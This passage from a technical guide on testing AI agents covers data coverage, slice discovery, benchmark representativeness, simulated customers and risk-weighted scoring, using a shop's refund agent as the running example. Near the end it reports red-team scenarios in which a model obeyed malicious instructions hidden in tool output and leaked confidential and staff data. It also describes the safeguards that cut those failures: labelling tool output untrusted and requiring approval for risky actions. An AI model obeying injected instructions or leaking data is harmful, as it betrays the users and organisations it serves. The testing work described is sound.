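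A simpler alternative to replaying the mirrored sample is to use the previous model's rate as the prediction. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the real rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Replay's advantage was in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in eight of 11. A shop that makes a minor update to its refund agent may therefore learn little more about the average from a replay than from last month's failure rate, and could spend more of its testing budget on the hazard set.

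## Finding gaps that the matrix does not list

The representativeness matrix can reveal gaps only along the dimensions its makers listed. Suppose the refund agent often pays too much when a customer bought an item with two cards, and nobody made payment method a dimension. These failures will fall into many cells and lower the success rate of each only slightly. The team has to work from individual episodes to find them.

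### Hidden strata in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean the presence of unrecognised subgroups that may affect a model's performance. Its most serious example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients without one most need a diagnosis.

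The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it showed a drain:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of the model's positive calls that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. About 80% of the cases had a drain, and these cases largely determined the overall score. The model had probably learned in part to recognise the drain used as treatment.

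More detailed labels can expose hidden groups if someone thinks of those groups in advance. A radiologist subdivided the cases for a hip-fracture model, which showed that the model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found hidden subgroups that were rare, poorly labelled, hard to distinguish or linked to a misleading cue. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures do not always match the attributes developers have recorded.

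The shop's archive could contain a cue like the chest drain. If clerks typed "photo checked" into the order notes before they paid a damage claim, an agent trained on those records might learn to look for the note instead of judging the claim.

### Measuring distance from the training data

One way to find unfamiliar episodes is to measure how far each one lies from anything in the training data. This requires an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model produces for each item, with similar items getting similar numbers. The procedure has five steps:

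1. Use the same model to produce an embedding for every training episode and every operational episode.
2. For each operational episode, find the distance to its nearest training example. The distance to the fifth or tenth nearest is safer, because one stray example can make a gap look filled.
3. Measure the same distances for episodes that come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training. These show what is normal.
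4. Flag the operational episodes that lie further away than, say, 99% of those held-out episodes.
5. Read the flagged episodes and look for what they have in common.

If the limit flags 1% of the held-out episodes and 4% of the operational ones (invented figures), the operational data contain about three more unfamiliar episodes per hundred than chance would produce.

A related method looks for thinly filled regions within a single dataset. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a data-checking library, describes two versions. The simpler one calls an item uncovered if fewer than k others lie within a fixed radius:

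r = (1/√π) · [2k · Γ(d/2 + 1) / n]^(1/d)

Here n is the number of items, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula assumes that the items are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. It works acceptably in two dimensions, where 2,000 items and k = 20 give a radius of 0.08. In 128 dimensions the radius is 2.7, but two random points in the cube are about 4.6 apart. Almost no item would have 20 neighbours within the radius, so nearly everything would count as uncovered even if the data were spread perfectly evenly.

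The adaptive version measures the distance from each item to its k-th nearest neighbour and flags a chosen percentage of items with the largest distances. This suits real embeddings better, but a team that chooses 1% will get 20 flagged episodes out of 2,000 however good its data are. The team can use the result to decide which episodes to read, but not to measure coverage.

DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset* tests embeddings on 2,130 small photographs with deliberate faults. Seven of the eight classes present have 300 images each, so simple counts make them look healthy. But the ships are 300 slightly altered copies of one photograph, a third of the trucks are copies of another, and the cars are blends of just two pictures. Three measurements exposed them:

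| Class | Spread (typical class = 1) | Evenness of variation across directions | Share in unusually close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Cars | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Trucks | 0.90 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Dogs (no planted fault) | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0% |

The measure of close pairs was 0% for the ships, although every ship was a near-copy of the others. A team that used only that measure would have missed the worst class.

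The tutorial sets its limits by hand, at half the median for the first two measures and 10% for the third. For evenness of variation, the limit is 0.1975, and the trucks narrowly passed with 0.1990. A limit set by hand can therefore affect whether the report includes a gap. Held-out episodes are a better basis for the limit, and the team should also record how the list of flagged episodes changes with the limit.

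### When an embedding hides the danger

The refund agent might receive the messages "Please refund this to the card I paid with" and "Please refund this to the card I added today". Their wording is almost identical, so a text embedding is likely to place them close together. But the second is a natural request for a thief who has taken over an account. If the training data contain thousands of examples of the first, the second will have a close neighbour, so nobody will review it as a possible gap.

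An embedding can also separate messages that mean the same thing. The MLEAP Consortium found this with speech when it compared a set of three recordings with a copy of itself. The similarity score should have been 1, but three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the embedding model produced different numbers each time it processed the same recording.

They then switched to other models and compared three pairs of commands with the same meaning but different wording, such as "Increase the sound" and "Volume up". Over ten runs, the average score ranged from 52% to 86%, depending on the model. Simpler distance measures did not consistently match the paired commands either. The results showed that these embeddings did not suit the task, but three pairs are too few to judge speech embeddings in general.

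The tested model's own embedding may also lack the variation that causes its failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to its task. The paper adds that distance-based alarms catch stark outliers but are less reliable at detecting subtle changes in how a machine takes an image.

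To test an embedding before relying on it, a team could write 50 pairs of episodes that differ in one fact that changes the correct action, and another 50 pairs that differ only in wording. If the embedding places the first set of pairs no further apart than the second, it is unsuitable for finding dangerous gaps. Including the account history, tool results and agent's actions in the embedding should help, since the customer's message often lacks the fact that determines the correct action.

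### Searching for groups with high error

Distance shows where the data are thin, but an agent can also fail on familiar-looking episodes. Slice discovery starts from the failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding subsets in which:

Average error in the slice > average error overall + ε

The threshold ε is the smallest difference worth reporting. The members of a slice should be similar enough that a person can interpret the slice. The search needs data the model was not trained on, because a model may make almost no mistakes on its training data.

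*HiBug2* (2025) divides most methods by the order of their steps. Some cluster the failures, then ask a person or another model to describe each cluster. Others give every item descriptive tags, then search for combinations of tags with high error. Tagging first makes the groups easier to understand, but it can only find failures that the tags describe.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered their X-rays using k-means, a simple method that divides items into a chosen number of groups around central points, and compared the groups with high and low error. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A person comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate known subgroups. For instance, metal implants appeared in 29% of one group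 and 26% of the other.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a later method called Domino. It takes an embedding from a separate, general-purpose image model, which may retain features that the tested model ignores. It then sorts the images into groups, 15 in this study, according to a score:

Match with a group = size of the group × fit of the embedding × (fit of the model's prediction)^γ

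A larger γ gives more weight to the tested model's predictions.

To create failures with known causes, the researchers added two marks to chest X-rays: a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of images with the disease and on 40%, 30% or 20% of those without it, so the model could learn to rely on the marks. They treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing performance on images with and without the lines missed the larger gap caused by the tag. Domino found groups of images that revealed this gap without any information about either mark.

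On unaltered chest X-rays, Domino found groups in which the model was less than 60% accurate, while it was about 90% accurate in most groups. None of the recorded attributes revealed accuracy this low. On photographs of skin lesions, Domino found a group of 738, only 17 of them malignant, where accuracy was 5%.

The skin result is less striking than it looks. Only about 2.3% of the 738 lesions in the group were malignant, so the model's 5% accuracy means that nearly all of them were false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues gave the model's predictions a high weight when they formed the groups, which may have gathered the false alarms together. The groups did match visible features such as lesion colour and area, so they were not arbitrary. But as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so their strongest evidence comes from the marks they added.

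Two other recent papers support a similar conclusion. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that most images in each slice it found came from the same known failure. The paper acknowledges that its measure can favour many small slices over a few large ones, so a method could score well while splitting one failure across many slices. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks leave out failures that depend on how objects in a scene relate to one another.

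These tests all use images. An agent's failures often depend on the order of events, and such failures may be even harder to find. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to retest language-model systems after a change, but success in finding planted marks on X-rays is weak evidence that a method will find a double refund after a third retry.

Chance also produces groups that look bad. Suppose the refund agent fails in 10% of all episodes, and the team divides 450 episodes at random into 15 groups of 30. There is a 68% chance that at least one group will have a failure rate of 20% or more. An algorithm that searches for groups with high error will find such chance groups more often than random division does, so the team needs new episodes to confirm any group it finds.

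### Testing the name of a cluster

A cluster is useful only once someone can say what it contains. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied whether people can do this correctly. They used Domino and another discovery method to find 40 groups of images on which an object-detection model had performed badly. They showed 15 participants these groups, along with random samples of the model's errors for comparison, and asked them to describe the kind of image on which they thought the model performed badly.

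The researchers then checked 180 of these descriptions. For each one, they found up to 40 more matching images and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a sample from the whole class. For example, if "stop signs in snow" described a real weakness, the model should also do worse on other images of snowy stop signs.

Participants described groups from the discovery methods correctly more often than they described random errors correctly. But the number of images that matched a description did not predict whether it was correct. Participants also explained the same group differently. A description can fit every image in a group without explaining the errors, because the model may do well on similar images outside the group.

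The refund team could make the same mistake. Suppose most of the overpayments in a cluster involve birthday presents, and someone names the cluster "gifts". The real cause may be that customers often split the cost of a present between two cards. To find out which explanation is right, the team should test new gift orders paid with one card and new ordinary purchases paid with two. Until then, collecting more gift orders for training could waste the budget and leave the fault in place.

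### Reading surprising cases

The discovery of the chest-drain problem depended on a specialist who understood what a drain meant. Software can choose which episodes an expert reads, but someone has to recognise why a detail matters. For the refund agent, a review could work as follows:

1. Select failed episodes, episodes far from the training data, and the real episodes that a classifier most easily distinguishes from test data. Add a random sample of apparent successes.
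2. Remove the agent's decision and ask an experienced clerk what they would do and what seems unusual.
3. Reveal the decision and discuss any disagreement.
4. Write down the suspected condition in terms that another person could use to find more examples.
5. Test it on new episodes and, if it matters, add it to the matrix as a dimension.

Apparent successes are included because the scoring may be wrong. If an automatic check counts every completed refund as a success, a refund paid to a polite fraudster will never appear among the failures.

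Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that error audits depend on the reviewer noticing a pattern and may miss rare but important groups. A clerk who reads 300 random episodes has a 14% chance of seeing a situation that occurs once in 2,000. Directing the clerk towards unusual episodes raises that chance only if the embedding or classifier can detect what is unusual about them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

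Even after all this work, some situations will be absent from the logs. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives their combined frequency without identifying any of them. It uses only the number of types that have occurred exactly once, f₁, and the total number of observations, n:

Estimated share of future cases of an unseen type = f₁ / n

Suppose the shop sorts 2,000 logged conversations into types and finds that 60 types occur exactly once (invented figures). The estimated share of future conversations whose type is missing from the log is 60/2,000, or 3%. That would be about 1,500 of the next 50,000 conversations.

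This works because the next real conversation is in almost the same position relative to the full log as a randomly chosen logged conversation is relative to the other 1,999. The chosen conversation has a 60 in 2,000 chance of being the only one of its type, so the next real conversation has almost the same chance of being a type that is not in the log.

Let pᵢ be the true share of type i. The expected share of unseen types after n conversations is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same share after one fewer conversation. The estimate's standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. If f₂ is 20, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 2% to 4%.

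The calculation assumes that future conversations come from the same distribution as the log. Christmas, a new product, a new version of the agent or a change in which customers reach it would break this assumption.

The estimate also assumes that the conversations are independent. If one thief tries a new trick from five stolen accounts, the log records it five times, so the trick no longer counts as a type seen once and the estimate is too low. Tagging errors usually make the estimate too high, because a mistaken tag can create a type that appears only once. If 20 of the shop's 60 single cases were such errors, the estimate should have been 2%.

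The estimate depends most on how the team defines a type. If the shop treated every different wording as its own type, nearly all 2,000 conversations would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If it used only the five request types, no type would occur just once and the estimate would be zero. The choice is harder for agents because small differences in tool results produce so many possible sequences. The team should define its types before counting, and separate two conversations only when the difference could change the correct action or the risk.

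A team can check the estimate by splitting its log by date. If the estimate from the first 2,000 conversations is 3%, about 30 of the next 1,000 should be of types absent from the first 2,000. If there are 70, the work is changing or the conversations are not independent, and the shop shouldn't use the estimate to predict next month. Even a correct estimate doesn't measure harm. The unseen 3% could be harmless questions about gift wrapping or include a new way to empty customers' accounts.

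### What the MLEAP experiments found

The MLEAP Consortium compared many of these techniques directly. Its target applications were speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection in aircraft inspection images, and collision avoidance for drones. For the first trials, the researchers replaced the speech and inspection data with familiar public or in-house datasets, but they used the real collision-avoidance tables from the start.

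| Method | Data in the first trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, which projects many columns onto a few axes | Collision-avoidance tables | Inconclusive |
| Search for maximal uncovered patterns | Passenger list of the *Titanic* | Useful overview, but sensitive to the chosen minimum |
| Entropy, used as a measure of image complexity | Everyday photographs, field plants | Showed differences in complexity |
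| Similarity scores between embeddings | Speech commands | Unstable and slow |
| Cleanlab, an existing data-checking tool | Handwritten digits | Found odd and mislabelled images, but depended on the model |
| Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that an input activates | Handwritten digits | Promising for finding unusual inputs, but sensitive to its threshold |
| Distance from the boundary between classes | Handwritten digits | Showed which digits the model confused |

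The collision-avoidance tables seemed the easiest case because the researchers believed they were complete. They expected the projection to show an even cloud of points, but it showed bands with clear gaps between them. Nearly all the variation lay along one axis, so the second added almost nothing. While preparing a different method, they noticed that most columns contained only 5 to 12 distinct values, which probably explained the gaps. They learned more from counting the values in each column than from the projection, though they still had to check whether the columns were on comparable scales.

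Cleanlab gave more useful results. It flagged 3,445 possible problems among 60,000 handwritten digits, including 2,602 outliers and 120 labelling errors. Some of the flagged images were almost unreadable, and others clearly had the wrong label. When the researchers repeated the test with a classifier that was 75% accurate instead of 97%, Cleanlab flagged clear digits as outliers and paired zeros with ones as near-duplicates. These flags were mostly due to the weaker classifier's faults.

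The field-plant images show why the results of one method should be checked with another. Two teams had photographed the plants with different types of camera, but the entropy of their images followed similar patterns, so the researchers suggested that one team's data could represent the other's. However, entropy measures complexity, and images of entirely different plants can be equally complex. The consortium needed an outside list to find the missing plants. It compared the same collection with a botanical survey and found images of only 4 of the 48 families of weeds spreading in Europe.

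After the further trials on aviation data, the consortium judged the results for images and tables encouraging but reported nothing helpful from the speech embeddings. It found no method sufficient on its own. Most of the tools had other purposes, and each worked only on certain kinds of data. Better software also can't solve the more basic problem that measuring completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing everything that can occur and how often, which the team doesn't know.

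*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes a way to combine imperfect methods. A team chooses a measure of data quality, identifies the kind of fault it might expose, and collects new cases if the data fall short. It then tests the model on those cases and repeats the process with another measure. Sahu and Carlan tried this on recognition of stop signs and railway tracks. Performance fell on the enlarged test sets, which they take as a sign that the new cases exposed weaknesses.

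A lower score on the new cases is good evidence of a weakness only if those cases are realistic, because added noise or requests outside the ODD can also make a model fail. If the refund agent handles a newly discovered situation well, those episodes still fill a gap in the evidence. A team that kept only the cases that caused failures would get a harder test set but lose its record of where the agent works.

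## Checking test suites for language-model agents

Teams building language-model agents often start with a test suite someone else wrote. Public suites, known as benchmarks, are cheap to run and allow comparison with other agents. But a high score suggests that an agent will do its own job well only to the extent that the test tasks resemble that job. To check this, a team can sort the tasks by kind of work, then compare their tools, sequences of actions, users and consequences with those in its own records.

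Suppose the shop is considering a public suite of retail tasks for its refund agent (all figures are invented):

| | Public suite | Shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charges | 1% | 10% |
| Episodes in which a tool times out | 0% | 2% |
| Episodes that follow the sequence "look up order, check policy, refund" | 30% | 70% |
| Customers who give their order number unasked | 90% | 35% |
| Refunds over £500 | 0% | 1% |

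The suite has almost no disputed charges, no stalled payments and no expensive mistakes, but a manager could easily accept it as relevant because every task is about retail.

### Sorting tasks by kind of work

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. They took their description of work from O*NET, a US government database, and arranged it in two hierarchies. One divides 23 job families, such as management and legal work, into occupations and then tasks. The other divides work by skill, down to 41 activities such as getting information.

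The researchers gave the language model GPT-5 each task's instructions and the whole hierarchy, and asked it to list every category that applied. To limit the cost, they drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until further batches added hardly any new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. A category counted as covered if it had at least one task.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41 activities). The broadest single benchmark was GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, which covered 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, covered 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills.

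These figures depend on the quality of the labels. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of them, but the paper describes this check in two different ways. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In an appendix, three annotators checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The annotators in the appendix judged labels they could already see, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. Some tasks also have no single right label. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

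The benchmarks matched the proportions of real work much less closely than the coverage figures suggest. Computer and mathematical work dominated the tasks but makes up only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although a language model classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The tasks mainly required the skills of getting information and working with computers. Few involved dealing with other people, which makes up most of a refund agent's job.

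### What employment shares are good for

Employment shares are useful to people who fund or compare general-purpose agents. They show that a high average across public benchmarks is mostly evidence of programming ability, and that an agent for lawyers would need other tests.

Employment figures do not give the shop its deployment distribution, because they count people, while the shop needs to know how often each kind of request arrives. For each skill, Wang and colleagues multiply the number of workers in each occupation by a rating of the skill's importance there, and caution that the result does not count the workers who use the skill. Even an exact count of the customer-service staff who use a skill would combine banks, airlines and telephone companies, and would not cover tricks that customers try only on software.

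Tests for a specialised agent also don't need to span the economy. TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, covers 2 of the 23 job families. That narrow coverage is a weakness in a test of general ability, but it doesn't matter to a company whose agent only plans trips.

The shop can use the same method with its own list of situations in place of O*NET, assigning each benchmark task to a cell of its matrix. This shows only that the tasks are relevant. Wang and colleagues point out that a task can belong to the right category and still omit the scope, context and complexity of the real work. For example, a benchmark task about a damaged item might involve one order and a clear photograph, while the shop's customers send blurred photographs and forget which order they mean.

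### Generating new sequences of actions

Two suites can contain the same requests and still exercise different actions. Authors of benchmarks usually write a story about a customer first, then work out which tools the agent needs. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that this leaves many combinations of tools untested, so their method starts with the tools. They applied it to τ²-Bench, a public test of airline, retail and telecoms agents in which a language model plays the customer. The method, TASTE, has four main steps:

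1. Learn which sequences of tools are plausible. The program proposes sequences, a language model judges whether each could arise in a realistic scenario, and the program updates its probabilities.
2. Generate 2,000 different sequences and group similar ones. Take the central sequence from each group, so that the selection is varied but avoids outliers.
3. Write a customer, a request and database records around each sequence. Check that an agent with partial, scrambled hints can complete the task.
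4. Make the task harder, for example by having the customer give wrong information or by adding a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

In the first step, the program scores each possible next tool by what followed the previous two tools in earlier sequences:

Score = share in plausible sequences ÷ (share in implausible sequences)^λ

A larger λ gives more weight to the implausible sequences. For instance, changing a reservation after cancelling it would appear mostly in implausible sequences and get a low score. The judge accepted 86.7% of the trained program's sequences, compared with 6.7% of sequences made by choosing tools at random.

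The researchers measured variety in several ways. Weighted edit distance adds up the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Replacing a tool with one that has a similar function counts as 0.33, replacing it with a less similar one counts as 0.66 if both read data or both change it, and any other change counts as 1. The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct runs of tools by the total number of runs. For example, "look up, check, refund" and "look up, check, refuse" contain four pairs of neighbouring tools, of which three are distinct, so the ratio for pairs is 0.75. Compared with the original benchmark, edit distance rose by up to 124% and the type-token ratio by up to 111%. Entropy, which is higher when tools are used more evenly, rose by 35%.

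Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of an agent and a simulated customer and report relative drops in success of 5% to 80%. The 80% drop was on the airline tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.40 to 0.08 on a strict measure that requires success in all three attempts. On single attempts, the largest drop was 74%. The reported range leaves out two results in the paper's table. One pairing stayed at 0.47 on the retail tasks, and another rose from 0.28 to 0.31 on the telecoms tasks.

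Deliberate obstacles, added in the last step, explain a large part of these drops. Success on airline and retail tasks was 36% to 55% lower after that step than before it, so variety alone did not cause the drops.

### Why harder and more varied tasks may be less representative

Keren and colleagues want benchmark tasks to reflect common patterns of tool use, but their method does not use records of what customers ask for. A language model judges plausibility, and the researchers chose the distribution of sequence lengths. They examined by hand the 15 tasks that no pairing solved and found them all valid, but they counted a task as valid if an agent could complete it, however rarely a customer would ask for it.

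Suppose the shop has an old suite of 20 tasks and uses a similar method to write 20 new ones (invented figures):

| Sequence | Share of real use | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order, check policy, refund | 70% | 14 tasks | 1 task |
| Look up order, check policy, refuse | 20% | 4 tasks | 1 task |
| Look up order, ask for photo, refund | 8% | 2 tasks | 1 task |
| Look up order, refund, time-out, check payment | 2% | 0 tasks | 1 task |
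| Sixteen sequences absent from the records | 0% | 0 tasks | 1 task each |

The new suite is far more varied and includes the time-out that the old one missed. But it matches the proportions of real use much less closely, with a total variation distance of 83% compared with 2% for the old suite, so the shop shouldn't use the new suite's score to predict next month's failures. Someone who knows the work has to decide whether the sixteen unrecorded sequences include a dangerous one that nobody has met yet or are just requests that no customer would make.

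The method is still a cheap source of candidates for a hazard set. Keren and colleagues spent $725 to generate 278 tasks.

### Simulated customers who are too helpful

A language model can play the customer in thousands of test conversations overnight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models substitute for people. They ran the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with 451 people playing the customers in one condition and 31 language models playing them in the others.

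The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. A team that relied on that simulator would see about 40% fewer failures than people would encounter. The simulated customers also wrote differently:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
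| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers up front, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. The agent then never has to find out missing details, so testing could fail to reveal that the refund agent tends to guess which order a customer means.

Four simulators built specifically to imitate users produced success rates below the human figure. The researchers attribute this to trouble following complex instructions, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructing a model to behave more like a person brought some features closer to human behaviour, but an overall index of similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

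Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-bench's retail tasks. They first ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

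Across the six levels, the average success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with US participants. The gap at each level averaged 15.1 points, but the errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the overall averages. Some of the gap at the lowest level may be due to chance, because the researchers chose tasks on which all five simulated runs had failed, and further runs would probably have included a few successes.

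On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model simulating the customer changed. Switching simulators between tests could therefore make the refund agent appear better or worse even if the agent itself had not changed.

A single simulated customer also can't reveal differences between groups of real ones. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

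Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, for reasons such as misunderstandings or incomplete requests, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated customers. A team that tests only with simulators may spend its time on the agent's execution errors and neglect the agent's ability to clear up confusion.

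Both studies are also limited because their participants were playing a part. Someone pretending to own a broken television may be more patient than a customer who has really lost £500.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) offers a narrower check by scoring the simulated user separately from the agent. It can catch a simulated user who gives a telephone number before the agent asks for it. The task then no longer tests whether the agent would ask, even if the agent's score stays the same. The check measures only whether the simulator follows its instructions, and a simulator could follow them perfectly without resembling a person.

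Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The team should then report whether the agents rank the same with simulators as with people. If one version of the refund agent does better with simulated customers and another does better with people, the shop has reason to trust the result with people.

### Tools that never fail

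In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks for giving agents clean tools and stable interfaces, when real tools can be slow, noisy or partly broken. If the test version of the shop's payment tool always responds, the suite will miss any double refunds that time-outs cause.

Adding random error messages is only a partial solution. A payment can time out before or after the money leaves the shop's account. Retrying is right in the first case but pays the customer twice in the second. If the test tool never records a payment when it reports an error, an agent that always retries will get full marks. The tool therefore needs a ledger of what it has paid, separate from its replies to the agent, and the suite needs to include both kinds of time-out.

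*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded tool results so that every agent gets the same data. If an agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, it receives an error, so the test may fail an agent that found a valid new way to do the task. Replay suits comparisons between agents, but the shop needs a working copy of its payment and order systems to see what happens after an unexpected action.

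### Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

According to Wang and colleagues, benchmarks favour work with clear instructions and results a program can check. A τ-bench task, for example, has one correct final state of the database. This makes grading easy and repeatable, but it discourages task writers from including requests that competent people might disagree about.

For the refund agent, a claim about a late parcel with tracking data is easy to grade. It is harder to grade a return request for a jumper that the customer calls unworn but the clerk thinks smells of smoke. Suppose 30% of real requests need this kind of judgement, and the agent handles 75% of those and 95% of the clear ones properly (invented figures). It would handle 89% of all real requests properly, but a suite made only of clear cases would measure 95%.

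Automatic grading can also disagree with customers about the tasks it does include. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. The program was not necessarily wrong each time, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy, and other researchers have found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks. The shop needs both methods because they measure different things.

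Grading with a language model introduces its own bias. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. For requests that need judgement, two clerks could each list the outcomes they would accept before seeing the agent's decision. If their lists don't overlap, the policy is probably unclear, and the shop should clarify it before testing the agent.

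### Weighting tasks by their consequences

Few benchmarks take much account of how serious a mistake would be. Qi and colleagues rated seven benchmarks on eight dimensions. None covered social context. Two partly covered operational constraints and two partly covered the severity of consequences, but none had either as a main target. The ratings are experts' qualitative judgements, so another group could reasonably reach different ones.

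The paper proposes choosing a set of scenarios that maximises:

α · coverage + β · risk + η · combinations of pressures − γ · redundancy

The Greek letters set the importance of each aim. Each scenario also has a weight, which can reflect how often it occurs, how much harm a failure would do, or both. Qi and colleagues presented the formula as a design principle and did not use it as a fixed procedure.

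They tried the approach first on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with 24 scenarios. Each scenario had a severity from 1 to 5, and the score was:

Risk-weighted failure = total severity of failed scenarios ÷ total severity of all scenarios

The model failed four scenarios, whose combined severity was 17 out of a total of 81, for a score of 0.21. In two of them it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In the other two it sent confidential data outside the organisation and forwarded staff records under emotional pressure. The researchers then labelled all tool output as untrusted and blocked high-risk actions, as if a person had to approve them. After that, the model failed one scenario and scored 0.06.

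The second trial used 100 scenarios and 13 systems from seven model families. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 before the researchers added the same two safeguards to each system. All 13 systems then improved, and two reached zero. One system's score fell only from 0.46 to 0.44 because most of its failures came from harmful user requests, which the safeguard against hidden instructions does not address.

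The scenarios in these trials were synthetic, and the severities reflect their designers' judgement, so the weights did not come from observed deployment. Qi and colleagues leave using deployment logs and incident reports to later work. Their results are good evidence that the safeguards help in scenarios of this kind. But the scenarios are not a sample of real use, so even a score of zero cannot show how often an agent would fail in deployment.

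Severity alone can also mislead about total harm. Suppose customers ask about a delivery date in 25% of the shop's episodes, and a wrong date has a severity of 1. A payment stalls with an insistent customer in 0.8% of episodes, and a double refund there has a severity of 5 (invented figures). Although the double refund is five times as severe, multiplying severity by frequency gives the delivery-date questions about six times the weight of the stalled payments.

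That second answer depends on the scale, because a scale from 1 to 5 makes the worst mistake only five times as bad as the mildest. If a double refund costs the shop 200 times as much as a wrong date, the stalled payment again counts about six times as much. The shop should estimate costs in money where it can, and show how the result changes under other reasonable weights.

### Building a suite from the shop's own tools and logs

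No public benchmark will contain the shop's returns policy or its payment system. Kamiński and colleagues' framework can build tests for an organisation's own tools if those tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A language model uses the tool descriptions to generate goals that a user might have. An agent then pursues each goal using the live tools, except that any tool that can change data runs in a sandbox.

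When the agent succeeds, the framework turns the recording into a test. The test lists the effects a correct run must produce, any it must not produce, and which steps depend on earlier ones. For a refund, the test might require one payment of £40 to the original card and forbid a second payment. The grader checks these effects and ignores the wording of the agent's final answer. It also scores the original run against the new test, a check that led to the rejection of about a quarter of the draft tests.

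In a trial of 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 tool servers, the best model solved 51% of tasks in all three attempts. Average success fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools in succession to 13% on those that needed five or more. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of 750 results and on about 95% of its passes, so the grader was much more likely to fail a good run than to pass a bad one.

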